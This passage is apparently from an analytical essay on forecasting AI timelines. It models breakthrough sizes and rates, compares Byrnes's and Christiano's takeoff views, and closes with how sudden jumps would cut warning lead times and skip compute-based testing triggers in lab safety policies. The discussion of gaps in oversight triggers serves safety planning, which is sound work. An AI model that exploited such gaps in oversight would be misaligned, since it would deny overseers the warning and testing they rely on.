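| 5 OOMs | 0.7% | 6% | 20% |
| 10 OOMs | about one in a billion | 0.2% | 10% |

Forecasters can easily confuse the last two columns, because an exponential distribution of OOMs is a Pareto distribution of multipliers. Substituting x = log₁₀ m into the exponential formula gives

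P(M > m) = (m/10)^(−1/(s ln 10))

which is a power law in m. With s = 1.44, the exponent is −0.30, a tail so fat that the average multiplier is infinite. The average size in OOMs is still only 2.4, and a jump of 10 OOMs is very unlikely. A forecaster who describes breakthroughs as "fat-tailed" or "Pareto-distributed" therefore has to say whether that means the multiplier or its logarithm. Arrival dates depend on the logarithm, since a timeline model divides the remaining OOMs by a yearly rate.

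The historical record is not enough to choose among the three distributions. If one breakthrough came every ten years, the average wait for one above 5 OOMs would be 50 years under the Pareto distribution, 160 under the exponential and about 1,400 under the lognormal. Seventy years of AI research without such a jump would be unsurprising under all three. The seven technology jumps in the earlier table average about 1.3 OOMs. An exponential distribution with that average fits them well, since it would produce at least one jump as large as nuclear weapons in nearly 40% of samples of seven, but other distributions also fit them well.

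Small improvements are more numerous than large ones, and Grace suggests that their distribution might indicate how likely rare large ones are. Amodei's description can be used to show how much the estimate depends on the assumed distribution. If, for illustration, one in 50 of the gains above 1.2× reaches 10×, then about one in 2,200 would reach 77× if sizes are exponential in OOMs, compared with about one in 130 if they are Pareto in OOMs. A forecaster who regards the transformer as an unusually large ordinary improvement therefore has some reason to prefer the Pareto distribution, which has the fatter tail. If new architectures come from a different process, the small gains provide little evidence about their size, and the sample is again a single case.

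### Why recorded sizes mislead

Histories of AI rarely mention the many proposed architectures that gave no gain over the standard ones, so the average breakthrough they record is much larger than the average gain from a new idea. A forecaster can still use these breakthroughs to estimate size, as long as the breakthrough rate counts only events above the same minimum size. Combining a rate that includes small advances with sizes taken from the transformer would predict far too much progress.

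Estimates also depend on when they are made. The transformer's lead grows with compute, so an estimate made soon after its invention would have missed much of the gain. Later estimates can overstate the gain, because researchers keep improving the winning architecture and stop working on the one it replaced.

New methods can be poor at first. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. A working replacement took eight more years. Similarly, the first superconductor in a new class barely beat the old temperature record in 1986. A second reached three times that temperature a year later, and the record then rose much faster than before.

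Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a breakthrough's initial jump is only part of its effect. The move to reasoning models, for instance, gave a gain of roughly 10× at first, and the faster progress that followed added more than that.

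### The case for an enormous jump

Byrnes expects a breakthrough far larger than the transformer. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning algorithm, specified by a small genome, that enabled people to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how this algorithm works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

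He expects an AI based on a similar algorithm to need about 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022, perhaps a single gaming chip. He also thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research and at most about two years. In *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes's estimate can be roughly converted to OOMs. The largest training run up to 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth of a 2022 run is at most about 10²² FLOP. Crox's update of Davidson's model put full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP of effective compute. A method that achieved the same with 10²² FLOP would be a gain of at least 10 OOMs. A gain that large has a 10% chance under the Pareto distribution above and almost none under the lognormal. Byrnes himself would give no finite figure, because he thinks language models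 will never reach superintelligence without a new method.

Byrnes thinks the last stage would be short because a brain-like system would attract little attention until it could do intellectual work that language models can't, and by then most of the difficult research would be finished. Language models become useful quickly because they learn by imitating human text, but he thinks this also leaves them stuck near existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did.

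Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. In 2025 he answered the objection that somebody would already have found such a method by pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, had long carried a $1 million prize that nobody had claimed. He added that a proof can be simple and still hard to find. The example shows that a valuable discovery can take a very long time, but it doesn't show that this particular method exists, and Byrnes relies on the cortex to argue that it does. He expects language models to help find the method only as a research tool, like a search engine or a software library.

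### Arguments for a smaller step

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, because the worse version is easier. That version would already transform the economy and provide military capabilities almost as great as AGI's. A gain of 10 orders of magnitude could still occur, but over a series of systems, each somewhat better than the last. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

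The argument works only if the worse versions are useful. Aeroplanes that could fly only 1,000 miles were useful for many things, though they could not cross the Atlantic. But a nuclear weapon with less than a critical mass of material produces no chain reaction. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will be closer to the nuclear weapon, at least compared with existing language models.

Byrnes also can't think of anything that would make the improvement gradual. It would have to be an obstacle that allows impressive results but still prevents superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. Ryan Greenblatt replies that training efficiency would be such an obstacle. An early version might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses over a lifetime, and closing that gap would take considerable research. Because large data centres already exist, somebody would probably train the inefficient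 version on one of them more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions with language models, which would make the transition even more gradual.

Experience with language models gives each of them some support. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that researchers got close to the transformer's efficiency limit quickly, since later changes to the core learning algorithm probably improved efficiency by less than 10×. If the next paradigm is similar, few orders of magnitude of slow refinement will be left once it works. He considers the analogy fairly weak evidence. But the transformer needed five years, much more compute and new training methods before it led to ChatGPT. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to skip most of that work because it would depend much less on data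 and compute, but this is part of what he is trying to establish.

Scott Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten implies the smallest jump. He thinks a new paradigm would most likely begin at the level where language models stop improving and then progress at the same rate, because he expects leading labs to switch only after scaling stalls. He also expects the switch to be quick, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and labs now have the compute to train a new design at full size almost immediately.

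The available compute could also make the jump larger. Suppose a new architecture has the transformer's advantage in slope and starts with a 10× gain at 10²⁴ FLOP. If labs had to build up to 10²⁸ FLOP over several years, the gain would grow gradually to about 360×. If they already had that much compute, they would get all of it in the first full-sized training run. Labs have good reason to reject a replacement that performs worse than their current models, but that only sets a minimum for where the new paradigm begins. Alexander's argument doesn't rule out a much higher start.

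Byrnes's jump would also be smaller if language models kept improving before it happened. A new method could still go from useless to superhuman in two years, but it would surpass the best existing AI by less. If language models were already doing most AI research when the new method appeared, the world would have changed a good deal before the jump, much as Christiano expects.

### How much room is left

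A limit on how efficiently AI can learn would rule out the largest jumps, and estimates of that limit usually start from the human brain. Davidson and Houlden take Cotra's figure of about 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning and assume that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Efficiency could then improve by 4 orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person. They widen this to a range of 2 to 6.

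AI could also learn more efficiently than people do, because its training data and learning algorithm could be better and a computer does not share all the brain's physical constraints. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimates for these improvements add up to between 4 and 14 OOMs. They cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to reach human efficiency gives their total range of 6 to 16. For comparison, the largest measured gain they found was about 2 OOMs in three years, in the training efficiency of models at GPT-2's level.

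Using Crox's requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10²⁸ would put the brain 8.3 OOMs away. The two figures can both be right, because Crox's is the compute needed with older methods, while Davidson and Houlden start from a future system that already includes years of further algorithmic progress. A later breakthrough would therefore have less room for improvement, because earlier gains would have used some of it up.

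The brain is also an uncertain reference point. Byrnes's 10²² FLOP is a hundredth of Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, so either the brain does much less relevant computation than she assumed or his method would have to learn more efficiently than people do. Physics does not provide a firmer limit, because nobody has derived from it the least computation needed to learn what a human expert knows. It only limits how much computation a machine can do with a given amount of energy.

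Even a very uncertain ceiling is useful to a forecaster who chooses the fattest of the three tails, the Pareto distribution in OOMs, because without a ceiling it has no finite average. The average is about 2.2 OOMs if jumps above 6 OOMs are impossible, and about 3.0 if the limit is 16. The chance of a jump above 10 OOMs depends much more on the ceiling, rising from zero with a ceiling of 6 OOMs to 4% with a ceiling of 16.

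## What happens to a forecast when breakthroughs are added

The leading compute-based models don't include random jumps, so a forecaster needs a small separate model to work out how a given breakthrough rate and range of sizes change the arrival date. The one below uses round inputs for illustration, and its dates are not predictions.

### Steady growth plus random jumps

Let G(t) be the gain in effective compute after t years, in OOMs. It has a steady part and a random part:

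G(t) = g × t + X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t)

Here g is steady growth in OOMs a year, N(t) is the number of breakthroughs by year t, and each X is the size of one breakthrough in OOMs. The capability arrives in the first year when G(t) reaches the threshold, which is 6 OOMs in the running example.

Breakthroughs arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a year, and each causes a jump. The sum of the jumps is a compound Poisson process. The chance of no breakthrough in t years is e^(−λt), and average yearly growth is g, the growth without breakthroughs, plus λ times the average jump.

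The illustration assumes one jump per decade on average (λ = 0.1), each of 2.4 OOMs, or about 250×. That is slightly smaller than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the transformer at 2023 compute levels. Each jump takes effect immediately and leaves steady growth unchanged. Without jumps, compute adds 0.60 OOM a year and algorithms add 0.48, so gaining 6 OOMs takes 6 ÷ 1.08, or 5.6 years.

### Jumps on top of the full trend

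The simplest change is to keep all 1.08 OOMs of steady growth and add the jumps. The arrival date then depends on how many jumps have come early enough to help:

- With no jump, steady growth covers all 6 OOMs in 5.6 years.
- With one jump, it has to cover 3.6 OOMs, which takes 3.3 years.
- With two jumps, it has to cover 1.2 OOMs, which takes 1.1 years.

The chance of at least one jump in the first 3.3 years, and so of the capability arriving by then, is 1 − e^(−0.33), or 28%. In another 14% of runs, the first jump comes between 3.3 and 5.6 years, and the capability arrives that day. In the remaining 57%, no jump comes in time and the capability arrives at 5.6 years, so the median stays at 5.6 years while the average falls to 4.7.

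A forecast that adds breakthroughs to an extrapolated trend probably counts past breakthroughs twice. Suppose that over the decade used to fit the trend, small refinements to algorithms contributed 0.24 OOM a year and one new architecture contributed 2.4 OOMs. The total is 4.8 OOMs, so the fitted trend is 0.48 OOM a year. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a 2.4-OOM jump every ten years expects algorithms to contribute an average of 0.72 OOM a year. That is 5.2× a year, compared with 3× over the decade used to fit the trend.

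Actual algorithmic progress may be more uneven than in this example. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

Adding jumps is legitimate when the trend comes from years without one, as with Patel and Han's 1.24× a year for model recipes. At that rate, the wait without jumps is 8.6 years. Adding a 2.4-OOM jump per decade gives a 40% chance of arrival by 5.2 years and brings the median down to 6.9. (This leaves out gains from better data, which a full forecast would have to include.)

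### Jumps as part of the trend

A forecaster can avoid counting breakthroughs twice, and keep the 3× average, by subtracting their average contribution from the trend before adding them as jumps. One 2.4-OOM jump per decade adds an average of 0.24 OOM a year, half of the algorithmic trend. Steady growth therefore falls from 1.08 to 0.84 OOM a year, and average growth including the jumps stays at 1.08.

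With no jump, the wait is now 6 ÷ 0.84, or 7.1 years. With one early jump it is 3.6 ÷ 0.84, or 4.3 years. The chance of at least one jump in 4.3 years is 1 − e^(−0.43), so 35% of runs have arrived by then. After 4.3 years, a single jump is always enough to finish the journey, and the chance of arrival by year t is simply the chance of a jump by year t:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−0.1t)

The share of runs that have reached the threshold hits 50% at 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 years. At 7.1 years, steady growth alone is enough to reach the threshold, so the remaining 49% of runs all reach it then.

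The median is more than a year later than in the smooth forecast, even though average growth is the same. Most runs have no breakthrough in the first 5.6 years and are behind the trend at that point, while a minority are far ahead of it. The average date is 5.8 years, only slightly later than the smooth forecast's 5.6. It is later because jumps often overshoot the threshold, and the extra effective compute doesn't bring the date forward.

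### When a breakthrough is necessary

In both versions so far, enough compute would eventually produce the capability without a breakthrough. But if current methods lack something essential, the capability can't arrive until at least one breakthrough occurs, however much compute has accumulated. In a model of this case, a breakthrough is a requirement as well as a level shift.

Nothing changes in the first 7.1 years, because every run that arrives before then already contains a jump. The 49% of runs that would have arrived through steady growth now continue until a jump occurs. The formula 1 − e^(−0.1t) still applies, so the median is still 6.9 years. The 90th percentile is 10 × ln 10, or 23 years, and the average wait is 10.7 years.

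A forecaster who is unsure whether a breakthrough is necessary can mix the two versions. Suppose the chance that one is necessary is 35%. After 7.1 years, the only runs still waiting are the ones that need a breakthrough and have not had it:

chance of still waiting = 0.35 × e^(−0.1t)

This falls to 10% at 10 × ln 3.5, or 12.5 years.

| Version | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Average |
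|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 5.6 years | 5.6 years | 5.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Jumps added to the full trend | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Jumps replace half the algorithmic trend | 4.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| A jump is necessary | 4.3 | 6.9 | 23.0 | 10.7 |
| 35% chance that a jump is necessary | 4.3 | 6.9 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The 35% is what remains after Ryan Greenblatt's 65% for language models, an estimate that assumed AGI arrives before 2035. Worlds that need a breakthrough are less likely to reach AGI by then, so they must make up a larger share of all worlds than of the early arrivals. If the cut-off is eight years away, 55% of the runs that need a breakthrough meet it, as do all the runs that don't. To make up 35% of the early arrivals, the runs that need a breakthrough must start with 49% of the total weight. With that weight, the 90th percentile moves from 12.5 to 16 years.

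These long waits also assume that the breakthrough rate is known. In the Lindy estimate in Astral Codex Ten, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is t ÷ (t + 9). Under this estimate, the 90th percentile of the wait is 22.5 years if there is a 35% chance that a breakthrough is necessary, and 81 years if one is certainly necessary.

If a new architecture took two years after its discovery to reach full-sized training runs, every date that depends on a jump would be two years later. When a jump is necessary, the median would be 8.9 years and the 90th percentile 25 years. When a jump is helpful but not necessary, the latest date would stay at 7.1 years, but 40% of the model's runs would give an earlier one, down from 51%.

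### Changing the rate and the size

The next table shows results for different frequencies of 2.4-OOM jumps. Average algorithmic progress stays at 0.48 OOM a year, so when jumps are more frequent, steady growth accounts for less of it.

| One jump every | Steady growth, OOMs a year | Median if a jump only helps | Latest date if a jump only helps | Median if a jump is necessary | 90% date if a jump is necessary |
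|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.96 | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 13.9 years | 46 years |
| 10 years | 0.84 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 5 years | 0.60 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |

The rate of breakthroughs hardly affects the median if current methods would eventually reach the forecast capability without one. If a breakthrough is necessary, the rate almost entirely determines how long the long waits are, and halving it doubles the 90th percentile.

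A slowdown in compute growth, like the one Whitfill and colleagues consider, makes breakthroughs more important. Suppose compute growth halves after two years, to 0.30 OOM a year, while the other inputs stay the same. In this model, the wait then grows from 7.1 to 10 years without a jump, and from 4.3 to 5.6 years with one early jump. The median stays at 6.9 years because one jump is still enough by then.

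Size can also vary while the jumps' average contribution stays at 0.24 OOM a year, so that larger jumps are rarer.

| Size of each jump | One jump every | Chance of arrival within 3 years | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOM (2×) | 1.25 years | almost none | 4.9 years | 5.7 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 OOM (10×) | 4.2 years | 0.6% | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 2.4 OOMs (250×) | 10 years | 3.7% | 4.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
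| 6 OOMs (a million×) | 25 years | 11% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

When progress comes in small steps, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the forecast is close to the one for smooth progress. Rare, large steps make both a very early arrival and a later one more likely. The four cases have the same average rate of progress, so a forecaster who knew only that rate could not distinguish them, even though the chance of arrival within three years ranges from almost zero to 11%.

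### Date and overshoot

Once a jump is large enough to cover the remaining distance, making it larger does not bring the capability any sooner. After three years without a jump, steady growth of 0.84 OOMs a year has covered 2.52 OOMs, and 3.48 remain. A 2.4-OOM jump at that point falls about 1.1 OOMs short. Jumps of 4, 6 and 10 OOMs all cross the threshold on the same day, passing it by about 0.5, 2.5 and 6.5 OOMs.

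A takeoff model should include that overshoot, because the AI Futures Project and Davidson both use some measure of effective compute for the distance between milestones. If the 6-OOM threshold marked 20% automation in Davidson's model, the 4-OOM jump would leave nearly all of his 4-OOM gap to full automation. The 10-OOM jump would close the whole gap as soon as developers fully adopted the new method.

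The earlier disagreement about how jump sizes are distributed therefore affects takeoff much more than timelines. The table below compares a fixed jump size with the three earlier distributions, in which the smallest jump is 1 OOM. All cases assume steady growth of 0.84 OOM a year and one jump per decade.

| Distribution of sizes | Chance of arrival within 3 years | Chance that a first jump at year 3 is enough | If it is enough, chance of overshooting by more than 4 OOMs |
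|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2.4 OOMs | 3.7% | 0% | does not apply |
| Lognormal multiplier | 4.9% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Exponential in OOMs | 6.8% | 18% | 6% |
| Pareto in OOMs | 9.2% | 29% | 47% |

All four have a median of 6.9 years and a latest date of 7.1, because less than 1 OOM remains after six years and any breakthrough would cover it. The chance of a large overshoot varies much more, from one in several thousand to nearly one in two. A ceiling on efficiency would lower that chance in the Pareto case. If no jump could exceed 6 OOMs, the overshoot at year 3 could not exceed about 2.5 OOMs.

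When a breakthrough is necessary, a longer wait also increases the overshoot, because compute and small refinements keep accumulating in the meantime. If the first jump comes in year 15, effective compute reaches 0.84 × 15 + 2.4 = 15 OOMs, 9 more than the threshold. Compute is unlikely to grow fourfold a year for that long, but even if it stopped growing after seven years, the overshoot would be about 4 OOMs. Kokotajlo suspects, for similar reasons, that a late breakthrough would bring an extremely fast takeoff. The calculation assumes that the new method can make full use of the compute and refinements accumulated under the old one, which is doubtful for refinements that suit only transformers.

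### A change of slope

If progress is otherwise steady at 0.84 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a one-time jump of 2.4 OOMs shortens the forecast by 2.9 years, whether it comes in year 1 or year 4. A lasting increase in the rate of progress shortens the forecast more if it comes early.

Suppose a breakthrough doubles steady growth to 1.68 OOMs a year and does nothing else. (The move to reasoning models was followed by nearly a doubling in the yearly growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index.) The doubling halves whatever wait is left:

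| Breakthrough in | Arrival after a 2.4-OOM level shift | Arrival after a doubling of steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Year 5 | 5.0 years | 6.1 years |
| No breakthrough | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |

If the doubling happens at most once and has a 10% yearly rate, no run arrives before 3.6 years, because covering 6 OOMs takes that long even if growth doubles to 1.68 OOMs a year immediately. The chance of arrival within five years is 25%, compared with 39% for level shifts at the same rate. The median is 7.0 years, almost the same as with level shifts.

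A level shift and a doubling of the growth rate differ more after the threshold. The next 4 OOMs take 4.8 years after a level shift, because growth has returned to its old pace, and 2.4 years after a doubling. A doubling late in the run can therefore halve the length of takeoff while barely changing the arrival date.

A change in the return to compute behaves like both at once, and Forethought's point about late discoveries then affects the size of the jump. Take an architecture with a tenfold gain at today's scale and the transformer's 1.39 advantage in slope. With compute growing by 0.60 OOM a year, its gain in year t is

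1 + 0.39 × 0.60 × t OOMs

Researchers who found the breakthrough in year 1 would get a gain of about 17×, and those who found it in year 10 would get about 2,200×. A model that draws the date and size of the jump separately would therefore understate the overshoot in the runs where the breakthrough comes latest.

### Published models with random breakthroughs

The published model most similar to this one is in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the feedback loop in takeoff models. In the smooth version of that loop, growth speeds up until capability becomes infinite on a definite date. In practice, the equation stops being usable at that point.

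Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor, and the rate of new improvements is proportional to capability to the power 0.39. They vary the size of the improvements while keeping the initial average growth in the logarithm of capability at one doubling per 4.5 months. In the smooth version, capability reaches infinity in 16.65 months.

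| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Average date | 5% to 95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

As in the simpler model, larger and rarer jumps make both early and late arrivals more likely and push the average back. In this model, however, arrival can be delayed indefinitely because there is no progress between improvements, whereas the simpler model's steady growth eventually reaches the threshold by itself. Runs are usually slow because the first few improvements took a long time to come, which makes them similar to runs delayed by the lack of a necessary breakthrough.

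Their calculations also show overshoot. With tenfold improvements, the first doubling of capability takes 15 months on average, compared with 4.5 months when each improvement is a doubling. It takes longer because capability can't double until a tenfold jump occurs, and that jump goes far past the target.

They also prove that, for a given starting rate and average wait, the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. Their formulas imply that if each improvement is a doubling, the date typically deviates from a 19-month average by about 7 months, or by about 9 if the sizes vary in the way they analyse. The simpler model's fixed jump of 2.4 OOMs may likewise make its dates look too certain.

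Li and colleagues present this as mathematics and say the numbers are not forecasts. The size of an improvement is a free parameter that doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data. The higher chance of an early arrival also depends on what they hold fixed as that size changes.

Maresca (2025), an economics paper titled *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses a model with gates and no steady growth. It studies how households save when they expect AI to take over human labour, and this analysis requires a probability that transformative AI arrives in each year. In the model, transformative AI requires some number of technical breakthroughs, and there is a chance of one each month. Both the number and the monthly chance are uncertain. Any probability left after 60 years is counted as "never".

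With one required breakthrough and a known rate, Maresca's model is the necessary-jump version without the compute condition. At a rate of one breakthrough per decade, the median wait is 6.9 years if one is required, 16.8 if two are and 26.7 if three are. Maresca chooses the inputs so that the result matches existing forecasts by Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, rather than estimating them from the history of AI. The households in his model lower their expectations as years pass without transformative AI, but they do not keep count of the breakthroughs that have already happened. He suggests adding this count as an extension.

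### Whether the guesses are worth making

The rate and size of breakthroughs are guesses, and compute-based forecasts already contain many guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that highly uncertain parameters dominate the output of Davidson's model, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either his model or Cotra's. Adding more free parameters could make a forecast look better founded than it is.

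The objection is strongest for long waits. If a breakthrough is necessary, the earlier interval for its rate, from one every 3 years to one every 630, puts the 90th percentile of the wait anywhere from 7 to about 1,450 years. Only better evidence about the rate can narrow that range. A published figure of 23 years mostly reflects the assumption of one breakthrough per decade.

But a smooth model also includes a guess about breakthroughs, because the years used to fit the trend determine whether it includes past ones. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that effective compute is a simplification that "neglects many important features of algorithmic progress". A separate jump term lets readers change one of those features and see how the forecast changes. In the examples above, the size of a breakthrough barely affects the median date but greatly affects the overshoot, so a forecaster who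 cares only about the median doesn't need to specify the size precisely.

A harder objection is that existing forecasts are already uncertain enough to cover jumps. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That range is wider than any in the first table above, partly because he deliberately made the last date later than his model's 2062. Li and colleagues' mathematics gives the objection some support. When a forecaster is unsure whether the feedback in AI research is barely strong enough to accelerate progress, the chance of waiting longer than t years falls in proportion to 1/t, which is slower than the exponential fall in the necessary-jump version. Uncertainty about one parameter can therefore make very long waits more likely than random breakthroughs do.

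A wide enough range can adequately replace a jump term for someone who needs only a distribution of dates, published once. Forecasters already widen their ranges by hand. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He thought the model's figures were too confident, citing unknown unknowns among other reasons.

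The possible need for a breakthrough could explain cuts of that size. Suppose an Automated Coder might need a kind of breakthrough that comes once a decade, independently of everything in the model. A 20% chance of needing one would reduce the first figure from 70% to 60%, and a 26% chance would reduce the second from 90% to 80%. Halstead did not give this as his reason, and many other beliefs would fit the same two numbers.

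The assumption behind a forecast affects how the forecast changes with new evidence. Suppose five years pass with steady growth of 0.84 orders of magnitude a year and no jump, leaving 1.8 orders of magnitude to go. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate but was unsure of its value now has five years of data on it, expects to wait another 2.1 years, and sees almost no chance of arrival within the next year. A forecaster who allows for one jump per decade also expects to wait 2.1 years, but still gives a 10% chance of arrival within the next year.

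A research paper that described a new architecture and showed a large gain at full scale would also affect the two kinds of forecast differently. If the model has a gate, the forecaster can mark it as open and recalculate, which removes the long waits for a breakthrough. If someone widened the range by hand for unnamed reasons, the forecaster has no rule for how much to narrow it.

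## What this means for the time available to prepare safety measures

People preparing safety measures need forecasts of both the time until AI reaches a dangerous capability and the lead time between a usable warning of that capability and its arrival. A warning is usable if the people who would have to act hear it, believe it, and can still do something about it. Most published timelines give only the time until the capability arrives.

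A long wait for a breakthrough does not guarantee a long lead time. In the earlier example, where a necessary breakthrough comes only in year 15, effective compute is by then 9 OOMs past the threshold. If crossing the threshold was supposed to be the warning, and the danger begins 4 OOMs past it, both arrive with the breakthrough and the lead time is zero.

### From the warning to the danger

Davidson's 4-OOM gap gives a distance to work with, if 20% automation is the warning and full automation is the danger. With the jump model's steady growth of 0.84 OOM a year and no jump, the lead time is

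4 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 4.8 years.

A 2.4-OOM jump just after the warning cuts it to

(4 − 2.4) ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.9 years.

At one jump per decade, the chance of at least one jump in 4.8 years is 1 − e^(−0.48), or 38%. In 17% of runs, the first jump comes within 1.9 years, and the lead time is almost always 1.9 years. In another 21%, the first jump comes later, when less than 2.4 OOMs remain, and the dangerous capability arrives the same day. The average lead time over all runs is 3.9 years.

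The second group matters for planning. A team that schedules its safeguards for year 4, believing it has ten months to spare, is too late in 33% of runs. A team that finishes just before 1.9 years is too late in under 2%, because only two jumps in quick succession would make it late. The difference is this sharp only if all jumps are the same size. If sizes vary, a single jump can close the whole gap, with a probability of 4% under the lognormal distribution used earlier, 12% under the exponential and 25% under the Pareto.

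The pace of ordinary progress changes these figures too.

| Steady growth | Lead time with no jump | Lead time with a 2.4-OOM jump at the start | Chance of a jump before the no-jump date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 OOM a year (compute growth halves) | 7.4 years | 3.0 years | 52% |
| 0.84 OOM a year | 4.8 years | 1.9 years | 38% |
| 1.68 OOMs a year (all steady growth doubles) | 2.4 years | 1.0 year | 21% |

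The last row is closest to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The chance of a jump is lower in that row only because there is less time for one to happen. If faster research also doubled the breakthrough rate, the chance would return to 38%.

Real warnings can be much shorter than any of these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a Critical level of hacking ability, at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1, 25 days later,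 that it had.

The two judgements were only 25 days apart, and the model already existed when the first was made. During the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI published nothing that attributes Astra's hacking ability to a new architecture, so the case is evidence about how late companies recognise that a model has crossed a threshold, whatever the cause.

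### Rules that count compute

Companies and governments need rules for when to test a model or add safeguards, and several have based theirs on compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached 4× the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Because effective compute includes gains in algorithmic efficiency, a better architecture counted toward the 4× threshold, as did a larger training run.

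At 0.84 OOM a year, effective compute grows fourfold about every 8.6 months. A 2.4-OOM jump multiplies it by 251, just short of four fourfold increases (256), so a developer passes through almost four testing intervals at once. Steady growth would have spread them over 2.9 years.

The alarm still goes off, but only once, so the developer loses the three models in between, on which staff could have seen a dangerous ability in a weak form and tried out safeguards against it. The 2025 policy also asked staff to forecast informally how test results would improve before the next round, but that forecast is of little use if the next model is 250× away instead of 4×.

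Under the first version of the policy, from 2023, tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of 6 short of a dangerous threshold. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of it. It judged the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. A new architecture would break that condition. A 2.4-OOM jump is about three times the old margin of roughly 0.8 OOMs.

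A developer who knows that a new design is much more efficient can still increase capability gradually. If the best existing model used 10²⁶ FLOP, a design with a 250× efficiency gain should match it at about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer could train the new design at that size first, assess it, and then increase the compute fourfold at a time. The smaller runs use little compute, but the process takes months, during which a competitor might go straight to full size. If the efficiency gain grows with scale, each fourfold increase in compute has a larger effect than it would with a constant gain, so the steps have to be smaller.

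The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, has no such trigger. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company publicly deploys a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Reports are therefore due on schedule even if nobody can measure effective compute. Between reports, a new model prompts an analysis only if staff correctly recognise that it is significantly more capable or riskier.

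Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses effective compute, but only to illustrate one threshold. The policy treats AI research as automated if Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In a footnote's example, effective compute normally grows 9× in a year (3× from compute and 3× from algorithms), so at double speed it would grow about 81×.

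A year with a transformer-sized jump would easily pass that mark, since 9× and 251× multiply to about 2,260×. But if human researchers found the architecture, the doubling would not count, because the policy counts only a doubling caused by automation. This exclusion is deliberate, since Anthropic meant this part of the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The thresholds for weapons and for misaligned systems depend on what a model can do, so they would apply regardless of how it gained those capabilities.

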